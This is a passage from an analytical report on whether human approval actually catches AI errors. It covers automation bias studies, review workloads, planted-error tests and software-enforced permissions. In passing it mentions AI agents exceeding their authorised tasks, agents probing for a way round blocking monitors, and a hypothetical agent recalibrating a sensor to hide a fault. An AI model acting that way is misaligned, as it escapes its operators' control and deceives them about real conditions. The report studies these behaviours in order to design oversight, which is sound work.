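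Many organisations can also use the same model. If ten advisers each had an even chance of favouring either side of a choice, all ten would agree one time in 512. If ten teams each used the agent from the trial without assigning it a side, and each run had a 91% chance of producing its usual five choices, all ten would get those five choices about 39% of the time. A commander who saw ten matching reports might take them for independent confirmation. Human advisers who trained together also share habits, but rarely to that extent.

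AI can also remove people from the process who might have objected. In the case of the Chinese ship, one analyst with a chatbot apparently did the work of an analyst, a cargo expert and a report writer, any of whom might have asked why the manifest pointed to a nuclear programme. A commander also usually knows something about a staff officer's record and interests, and can ask other officers about the advice.

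In one respect, though, an AI adviser is easier to investigate than a human one. The power station could run its tool 100 times on the same vibration data, changing only the order of the options or the costs it lists, and count how often the recommendation changed. Repeating the test this way wouldn't work with the vibration engineer, who would remember their earlier answers.

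## How often people catch the AI's errors

The power station's engineer, shift manager and director can all reject the tool's advice, but that prevents a mistake only if one of them notices the advice is wrong. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how often people notice, usually by planting errors in a tool's output.

In *Automation Bias*, the psychologists Mosier, Skitka and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error people make when they let a tool replace their own search for information. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as keeping a generator running on the tool's recommendation when a handheld instrument shows dangerous vibration. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as a cracked bearing that an engineer would otherwise have looked for. An approval step gives people a chance to stop commission errors, but it does little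 about omission errors because the tool proposes nothing for them to review.

### Biased advice about hospital patients

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be a cause. According to MDedge, these counted as three separate assessments, so the accuracy figures are shares of assessments, not patients.

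Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three vignettes with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw images that explained the predictions by showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| | Standard model | Biased model | Share of biased cases that cancels the gain |
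|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | +2.9 points | −11.3 points | About 20% |
| With explanations | +4.4 points | −9.1 points | About 33% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If a share *q* of cases gets biased advice, the average change without explanations is 2.9 × (1 − *q*) − 11.3 × *q*, or 2.9 − 14.2*q*. This reaches zero when *q* is 2.9/14.2, or about 20%. If the share is any higher, the clinicians would do better on average without the AI.

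The calculation assumes that each effect stays the same however often the bias occurs. But clinicians who often met bad advice might start to distrust the tool, and those who rarely met it might check less. The calculation also assumes that all wrong diagnoses are equally harmful and that real patients and AI errors resemble those in the experiment. The 20% refers only to this kind of bias, because the 2.9-point gain already includes the effect of any ordinary mistakes by the standard model. The estimates are also imprecise. The break-even share ranges from 3%, using the least favourable ends of the study's confidence intervals, to 42%, using the most favourable ends.

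An average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose a model is biased only for patients over 80, who make up 10% of a hospital's cases. Accuracy for those patients would fall by 11.3 points, but average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, so the hospital might conclude that the tool was working well.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have helped clinicians spot the bias, but they did only about two points better with the explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The 33% in the table is therefore not firm evidence that explanations raise the break-even share.

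### False alerts in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began with much simpler tools. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed tasks like those of an airline pilot on a computer. They steered towards a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

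Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. The averages below are for correct responses, and the 6.0 is derived from the other numbers in its column.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
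| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which its instruction was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for those without it. They also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because the aid was usually right and helped them respond to events they would otherwise have missed or got wrong. By the same calculation as for the clinicians, that advantage would have disappeared if the aid had been wrong on about 20% of events instead of 12%. This figure matches the one for the clinicians, but probably by coincidence, because the two tasks have so little in common.

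A likely explanation for these errors is that checking took effort while the students were busy steering. Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain them, because the students guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The co-pilot in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve and so was not watching full-time, but few second signatories at a power station would watch full-time either.

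Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Mosier and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator that displayed a false engine-fire warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down. Some had previously said they would not shut down an engine because of such an alert alone, according to Stein's survey of this research in a paper on nuclear licence reviews.

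Obeying a fire warning may be reasonable when nobody can check it, as with an unverified recommendation to stop the generator. But these pilots could check the warning, and they did not do what they had said they would. Staff who are asked whether they would question the AI may answer sincerely and still be wrong.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that an inquiry had found the battery misidentified the aircraft as a hostile missile that homes in on radar. The inquiry found more than one cause, including the failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

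On 2 April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In Stein's account, operators in both cases acted on the system's classification of a target. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a more complicated account of the second case. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's review of the shootings.

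After the Tornado was lost, commanders put the launchers on standby so that they could recheck each target before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F/A-18 instead.

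The Tornado case fits the definition of a commission error reasonably well, because the crew relied on a wrong classification. In the F/A-18 case, nobody knowingly approved an attack. Commanders had added a human step as a safeguard, but the officer who performed it either did not know or did not remember that it would launch a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the crews had been trained to trust its software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. As in the crack-screening example, a low error rate could still produce many false alarms. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine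 real ones.

The system also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and almost certainly destroyed at least eight. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. A crew that questioned every alarm might have saved the two aircraft but failed to stop a missile.

Hawley traces the shootings to the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, after which the army reduced crews' training and experience. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He doubts that even good training would be enough, because people are bad at staying alert for hours while nothing happens and then judging an ambiguous situation in seconds.

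### People, AI and the two together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to test whether a person who approves AI advice adds something the AI lacks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse, which fits the earlier evidence on managers who overrule hiring tests.

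Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy* reports on a trial of 50 physicians that same year. ChatGPT, using GPT-4, had a median score of about 92 on difficult diagnostic cases on its own. Physicians with access to it scored 76 and those with conventional resources scored 74, so access gave physicians only a small part of the improvement the AI could have offered.

Later trials have found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, describes two of them. In a 2025 trial, physicians managed patients' care better with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed better with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view. The physicians did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

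If the law requires a physician to decide, the useful comparison is between physicians with and without AI, and the recent trials favour giving them AI. To learn whether a physician's approval makes an AI diagnosis safer, a hospital has to compare physicians using the AI against the AI alone. So far, the trials offer little evidence that approval improves average accuracy on cases of this kind, though physicians may still catch rare, serious errors that barely affect the average.

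In another recent study, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US physicians proposed a plan for a patient with chest pain, then consulted GPT-4 and decided again. Stein gives what appear to be the study's results, with accuracy rising from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other. The trial randomized whether each physician saw a white man or a Black woman, but every physician had AI help, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the case a second time.

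### How often wrong advice spoils a right answer

Studies that report only average scores do not show how often people follow bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of bad advice on 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each physician worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the group that received correct advice. Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes did not enable the physicians to find the planted errors.

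Pathologists who examined lung tissue did much better. In a trial from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), they made 5,264 assessments with AI help. The AI was wrong on 120 of them, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist adopted its error. That is 0.2% of all the assessments, but 10% of those on which the AI was wrong. The 10% figure is a better measure of how well people check, although the pathologists may have made their own mistakes on some of the other 108. Across the whole trial, AI help improved a diagnosis more often than it made one worse.

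*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Its participants estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side 67 times, correcting their own mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good on this measure. Time pressure did not make participants abandon correct answers more often, but when they did so under pressure, their estimates seemed to be further off.

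Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments. Stein found rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies, which suggests that the problem persists with newer tools. These rates are shares of all assessments, including those the AI got right, so they understate how often people follow the AI when it is wrong.

### Months of work with the same tool

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours and used invented cases or planted errors. Participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. On the other hand, they could not examine the patient again or ask a colleague, and nobody suffered if they were wrong. Planted errors are also far more common than a good tool's real ones, which gives participants more reason to stay alert than they would have at work.

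Few studies have followed qualified professionals through months of ordinary work, and none of those described here covered reactor operators or grid controllers. The best long-term evidence comes from medical screening. In Sweden, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent most low-risk images to a single radiologist. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do.

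A follow-up published in 2026 checked for missed cancers by counting those that appeared before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that radiologists missed more cancers because they relied on the AI.

People who rely on a tool may also become worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign patients at random, so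 seasonal changes or a different mix of patients might explain part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

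| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did no better or worse after using the AI than before. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage. For them, the data are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, while the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%.

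The two studies do not directly contradict each other. They counted different growths, and when the researchers measured the doctors' unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show much about them individually. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but these studies do not establish how common it is or how quickly it happens.

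Researchers could at least look for a loss of skill in Norway, because the doctors performed about 1,500 colonoscopies after they stopped using the AI. But the power station's vibration engineer may see a failing bearing only once in several years. If the engineer became worse at recognising one, the station's ordinary records would probably not show this until the engineer and the tool both missed the same failure.

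## Making human approval a working check

Human approval can stop a bad recommendation only if the approver can notice the problem and is free to refuse. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that approval is meaningful only when the approver can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for more checks, and override the recommendation or send it to someone else. Without those powers, the approver may take the blame for an outcome they could not control.

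At the power station, a working approval would have seven parts, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Part | What it means for the shift manager | Evidence that it catches AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement recorded first | Writing down "run" or "stop" before seeing the tool's advice | Some, but mixed |
| Access to the evidence | Opening the vibration readings as well as the summary | Mixed |
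| Enough time | Ten minutes for a check that takes ten minutes | Little on how much is enough |
| Manual practice | Assessing some cases without the tool | Apparently untested |
| A real option to refuse | Having a workable alternative and no penalty for choosing it | Apparently untested |
| A written reason | Stating what they checked and found | Indirect |
| A route for dissent | Sending an objection past the director | Apparently untested |

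These parts overlap with five safeguards that Stein proposes for nuclear safety reviews: an independent first judgement, clear statements of the AI's uncertainty and limits, links from each finding to its evidence, regular reviews without AI, and named responsibility combined with monitoring of reviewers' behaviour.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Stein would require a qualified reviewer to make an initial assessment before seeing the AI's conclusion, but only for findings that matter to safety, because doing this for every finding would take too many resources.

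*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways to reduce overreliance on AI: making users consider the evidence for themselves and helping them understand how reliable the AI is. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first approach in 2021 with 199 people, who chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than simply showing suggestions with explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least.

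Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may do little to stop people from deferring to the AI when they are unsure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own, and 35.9% when they had the most. The analysis covered only 27 people, and because all of them answered first, it can't show whether answering first helped.

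Other results are less encouraging. Clinicians in the Everett trial improved with AI whether they or the AI went first, and analysts in the coin-toss trial often changed their position even after taking one.

Recording a person's judgement before they see the AI's advice also helps show how often the advice changes their mind. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting accepted and rejected advice does not separate people who relied on the AI from those who already agreed with it. Suppose the shift manager accepts 98 of 100 recommendations. If they had already reached the same answer in 95 cases, they changed their mind in three. If they had reached it in only 60, they changed their mind in 38, and the station should find out why.

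### Evidence, time and practice

People may check better when they examine part of a problem without seeing the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI got 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's answers helped people when those answers were right but made no meaningful difference when they were wrong, and people adopted the wrong answers more often than not. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of the questions without seeing the AI's answers. The station could ask the vibration engineer whether a bearing's temperature reading matches a handheld instrument, without first showing the engineer the 2% estimate.

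Stein wants every AI finding to link to the documents, standards and facts behind it, and to show its assumptions and how close it is to a decision threshold. People can use a source document to catch a mistake that the tool's own explanation may repeat. With a link to the ship's manifest, for example, every reader of the false report about the Chinese ship could have checked it. But people don't always look at the evidence they have. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning had other indicators in front of them.

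The evidence on time is also mixed. According to Stein, one set of experiments found that time pressure had little effect on choices between possible gains but did affect choices involving losses, which are common in high-consequence work. In the study of tumour samples, time pressure did not make people abandon correct answers more often. Extra time may therefore achieve little on its own, but reviewers still need enough time to complete the check.

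Stein suggests that reviewers do selected work without AI on a regular schedule to maintain their skills. This requires the organisation to keep the underlying data, the older analysis tools and the manual procedures. He cites no trial showing that such practice helps people catch an AI's mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from aviation, where exposing people to deliberate automation failures in training reduces automation bias more than warnings do, but does not eliminate it. Because the station's generators rarely fail, its engineer could practise on old cases from other stations, including some that ended in failure.

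### Refusing, giving reasons and dissenting

A "reject" button gives the shift manager a real choice only if they can do something else, such as run at reduced power. Incentives can also discourage rejection. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that productivity targets may reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that overreliance can come from wanting to avoid responsibility as well as from too much trust. If managers have to justify every refusal but no approvals, approving is safer for their careers.

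Requiring a reason for both choices would remove that imbalance and might also make people check more carefully. Stein cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors. Stein adds that following a procedure did not give the same protection.

A written reason may not create that sense of accountability, especially if the AI drafts it or people repeat the AI's arguments, as many did in the coin-toss trial. A more useful form would require information the AI did not supply, such as "I took a second reading at bearing 3 and it was 2 degrees lower."

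Stein also wants reviewers to record their doubts, the alternatives they considered, and any disagreement with the AI. He warns that schedule pressure or damage to a reviewer's reputation can defeat a formal requirement for independent review. Under NASA's rule, a technical authority's disagreement moves the decision up a level, but this works only if someone is willing to disagree.

### An example from air traffic control

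Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for deciding who monitors an AI system, what information they need and how they can intervene. One of their worked examples is air traffic control, where AI can predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of possible collisions and recommend new flight paths. A recommended path might resolve one conflict but create another.

A controller who receives such a recommendation can:

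- accept it;
- override it and use their own judgement;
- modify it, for instance by adjusting the suggested path;
- ask a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff to verify it;
- temporarily disable that AI function and return to manual procedures;
- escalate the problem to technical support, or log it for later study.

These options matter because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while people investigate. A controller who could only accept or reject a path might approve a doubtful one for lack of an alternative.

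The framework also involves people beyond the controller. Supervisors watch the workload across the airspace and can split a busy sector in two. The system logs every action a controller takes, and engineers study which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected. Compliance staff can suspend a system. According to the example, this could fail if controllers have too much work, or if they and their supervisors are unclear about who is responsible for what.

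The example is a design exercise, so it provides no evidence of how many AI errors controllers would catch. It does suggest that the power station could inexpensively improve a screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" by adding "modify", "verify" and "escalate".

### Enforcing the limit in software

Pistillo and colleagues cite 2026 tests in which AI agents exceeded their authorised tasks, so a written limit alone is not enough. Zheng and colleagues treat proposing, approving and executing as separate permissions, and software can enforce that separation. For a cut in the generator's output from 500 to 400 megawatts, it could work like this:

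1. The tool's account can read a copy of the sensor data and add proposals to a queue. It cannot change any settings.
2. The shift manager approves a specific proposal with a smart card that the tool cannot use. The approval covers 400 megawatts and expires after 15 minutes.
3. A separate program holds the only credential that can change the generator's output. It acts only if the approval is genuine, still valid and identical to the proposal.

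Read-only access, which CISA's guidance also favours, does not stop the tool from misleading the manager. Separate credentials fail if the tool can press "approve" itself on a computer where the manager is already logged in. The third step also has to check that the proposal is exactly the one the manager approved, or someone could change 400 megawatts to 300 after the manager has agreed.

The log should record the tool's name, version and account separately from the manager's, and the station should store it where the tool cannot edit it. Logs help investigators afterwards but do not block actions. Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors that block single actions can leave an agent free to keep looking for a way round them. The station could therefore suspend the tool's account after several blocked attempts.

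Engineers can test these controls by trying to change the generator's output without a valid approval, which is easier than testing a manager's attention. But even perfect controls would show only that the manager approved the proposal, not whether they had thought about it.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which proposes limits on how its models behave. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must let a task fail rather than work around the rules. A model that behaved this way would treat a manager's refusal as final.

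*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) notes that the code covers the company's in-house models, so it would not protect a customer who uses another developer's model. Even a model trained on the final code might break it, so the station would still need separate credentials.

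### How much people can review

Suppose the company that owns the station uses AI tools at all its sites, and the tools make 200 recommendations a day in total. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 2,000 minutes, or just over 33 hours. If one person can review carefully for six hours a day, the company needs six reviewers. Two reviewers would have only 3.6 minutes for each recommendation.

If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, reviewers face two bad ones a day on average. Reviewers who catch 60% of them stop 1.2 and approve 0.8, which adds up to about 290 wrong approvals a year. The company could change that number in several ways:

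| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours a day | Wrong approvals a day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, ten minutes, catches 60% | 33 | 0.8 |
| One reviewer, five minutes, catches 40% | 17 | 1.2 |
| Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 67 | 0.32 |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 67 | 0.8 |
| One reviewer and a tool that is wrong half as often | 33 | 0.4 |

The 40% in the second row is an assumption. The last row assumes that reviewers still catch 60% of errors when errors are rarer, which may be optimistic. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If the better tool lowered the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 40%, they would approve 0.6 wrong recommendations a day. That is still better than 0.8, but only half the expected improvement.

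The company could also spend an hour on each of the 20 most consequential recommendations, but the other 180 would then need some other protection.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The company can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors and counting how many they find. It cannot calculate this from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

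Other industries already test human checks by planting cases with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. US clinical laboratories must process, along with patient samples, test samples whose known results are not disclosed to them.

If the company's reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. With two real errors a day, the reviewers would wrongly approve between about 0.5 and 1.1 a day. Halving the width of the interval would take about 200 planted errors. If the reviewers caught only 24 of 50 in the next test, the 12-point fall could easily be due to chance.

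The company should spread the 50 planted errors over many days. Planting them all in one day would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to about 21%, and the reviewers would soon notice. Planting one a day for 50 days would raise it only to about 1.5%. Pistillo and colleagues warn that even then, such tests probably overstate how well people do in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

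Planted errors should resemble the mistakes the tool makes, such as using data from the wrong bearing. Some should be omissions, because bad proposals alone don't test whether reviewers notice faults the tool fails to report. The program that executes approved actions must recognise and cancel every planted proposal, or the test could damage the generator.

Stein recommends blind tests together with records of how often reviewers change the AI's recommendations, how often they disagree and how thoroughly they check. Fewer changes could be an early sign of automation bias, but could also mean the tool has improved. If reviewers also caught a smaller share of planted errors of similar difficulty, that would suggest their checking had become less effective.

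### Proposals for AI companies

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for companies that use AI agents to develop new AI. They want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to draw up a reporting standard. On reserved decisions, companies would disclose:

- which major decisions only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model internally or shutting agents down;
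- what share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents people override;
- any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway.

A company first has to list the decisions it reserves for people, because otherwise nobody can identify a breach. According to the report, Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

The override test could catch approvals that have become a formality, but a company could pass it by refusing almost everything. A reviewer who rejects 60% of all proposals at random will reject about 60% of the flawed ones, so companies should report how many sound proposals their staff refuse as well. A company could also pass the test by planting flaws that are easy to spot, which is one reason to support the report's call for independent examination of what companies disclose.

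The report would also measure how many planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If a monitor flags 80% of the flaws and people catch 60% of those, together they catch only 48%. Companies have had outsiders test their AI monitors this way, but the report found no comparable public test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

Another measure is the time from an agent's action to a fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden surge of 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to review at Anthropic's reported pace of about 50 a week, although the company could presumably move faster in an emergency.

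### What checking costs

Approvals slow work down. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing that wait would make a session five times as fast, which gives companies a strong incentive to remove the person. The real gain might be smaller, since one person can run several sessions at once. At the station, a ten-minute review hardly matters for a decision about next month's outage, but it could be too slow when vibration is rising quickly.

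Reviewing also tires people, and Gaube and colleagues share Hawley's doubts about long periods of passive monitoring. Rotating reviewers and limiting their hours might help, but both would require more staff.

Finally, reviewers sometimes reject good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls these rejections "detrimental overrides", as distinct from "corrective overrides", in which people reject wrong advice. Of the company's 200 daily recommendations, 198 are right. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of those, they turn down 9.9 good recommendations a day while stopping 1.2 bad ones. Before counting the reviewers' pay, the review is worthwhile only if stopping a bad recommendation saves more than about eight times what refusing a good one costs.

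Suppose every recommendation is to keep a generator running, and each refusal means an early stop costing 0.4 million. A failure costs 10 million, and one in five wrong recommendations would lead to one. Stopping a wrong recommendation then avoids an average loss of 2 million, only five times the cost of an early stop, so the review would lose money. Counting injuries could reverse that result. The company could also have a second person check each refusal before anyone stops a generator. If that person reversed 80% of the mistaken refusals and none of the justified ones, the company would turn down about two good recommendations a day instead of ten, and the review would be financially worthwhile even without counting injuries.

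## Letting automation act within limits set in advance

Reviewing every recommendation takes staff and time, and some actions cannot wait for a reviewer. Machines already take many of these actions without a person's approval. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down, and some fighter aircraft pull up when about to hit the ground. A critic could reasonably ask why the power station's tool should need approval before it cuts the generator's output.

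People approved the reactor's shutdown years before it happened. Engineers proposed the conditions for it, a regulator agreed to them, and the machine acts only when they occur. Such conditions are pre-set limits, meaning that people approve them in advance and automation may act within them without approval for each case.

### Machines that already act alone

A reactor trip system compares measurements such as power, pressure and coolant flow with fixed settings. In a common design, four channels measure the same quantity separately, and the system shuts the reactor down when any two of them pass the setting. It does this by cutting the current to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods, which then fall into the core. If each channel had a 1% chance of failing when needed, independently of the others, three or more would fail together and prevent the automatic shutdown about once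 in every 250,000 times it was needed.

In the US, these settings are part of the technical specifications in the plant's licence. Federal rules require the company to choose each setting so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the plant reaches a safety limit. To relax a setting, the company generally has to ask the NRC to amend the licence.

The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of the ground, the system waits until almost the last moment when a recovery is possible, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Its designers chose this timing because earlier interventions would disrupt pilots flying low on purpose. Pilots can override the system,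 but when a pilot is unconscious, the only human decision is the one the designers and the Air Force made beforehand about when it should intervene.

Airline crews who obey a collision avoidance system are also carrying out a decision that regulators made in advance. EASA's Levels 2 and 3 and the US policy on autonomous weapons allow systems to act without separate approval for each action.

### One decision for many actions

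Suppose the station director lets the tool cut the generator's output automatically. When vibration rises at three in the morning, the tool reduces output from 500 to 430 megawatts. No one has to approve that cut at the time, because months earlier the director authorised every cut that meets the same conditions and accepted the risk that some would be unnecessary. If the rule causes five needless cuts a year at a cost of 20,000 each, the director has in effect agreed to pay 100,000 a year for a faster response.

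Approving a whole class of actions is harder than approving one. A shift manager can check the readings before approving tonight's cut, but the director, who approves a class of cuts in advance, has to anticipate situations that nobody has seen yet. The written approval therefore needs more detail.

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) includes a useful starting list. The law lets the state temporarily relax a rule for one company's AI product, under an agreement that must specify the limits on its use, the safeguards, the disclosures to consumers and the reports that auditors will need. An approval should also state what happens when a case falls outside the limits, and when the permission ends. This table applies the longer list to the station's tool and to a pilot in Utah, in which AI prescribes acne treatment:

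| What the approval states | The station's tool | The Utah acne pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Vibration between 5 and 7 millimetres per second in normal running | Adults with mild to moderate acne |
| Permitted actions | Cut output, but not below 400 megawatts | Prescribe approved drugs that patients apply to the skin |
| Forbidden actions | Raise output, restart the generator or change the limits | Prescribe oral drugs or controlled substances |
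| Fallback | Hold output steady and call the shift manager | Block the prescription or pass the patient to a physician |
| Later checks | Weekly review of every cut | Physicians' reviews and monthly reports to the state |
| Expiry | The next outage | 12 months, unless the state extends it |

Letting automation act within pre-set limits is easiest to justify when the fallback is safe. Withholding an acne cream for a few days does little harm, and a reactor is usually safer shut down. A grid operator deciding whether to disconnect a district may have no safe fallback, so approving automation in advance for that decision requires stronger evidence that it will choose correctly.

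### Fixed rules, learned models and general-purpose agents

An engineer can test a fixed rule thoroughly. If the station's separate protection software should stop the generator when vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second, the engineer can try readings just below and just above 7, then disconnect a sensor to see what happens. The engineer also knows that the software should stop the generator at 12, so approving the rule comes close to approving each action it will take.

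A learned model is harder to approve in advance. The acne system works partly from photographs, and no two patients send the same ones. Tests can estimate how often the model is right on similar patients, but not what it will do with the next patient's photographs. Whoever approves it accepts an error rate and assumes that future patients will resemble those in the tests.

With a general-purpose agent, the approver may not have a complete list of possible actions, and they can't weigh the risk of an action they haven't thought of. For example, an agent told to keep vibration below 7 could reduce the load, order a new bearing or recalibrate the sensor to show a lower reading.

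One solution is to constrain the model with fixed rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that future proposals for new prescriptions must include "deterministic, rules-based guardrails". The acne pilot already has several such rules. Its system must block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or score above 3.5 on a standard acne severity scale.

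Some of these rules depend more than others on the model being right. Simple software can refuse any drug that is not on the approved list, even if the model is wrong about the patient. The severity rule is weaker if the model works out the score, because a patient with severe acne would pass if the model scored them at 3. The pregnancy rule depends on the patient answering correctly. Approvers can therefore rely more on limits to what a system may do than on limits to which cases it may handle.

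### The acne pilot

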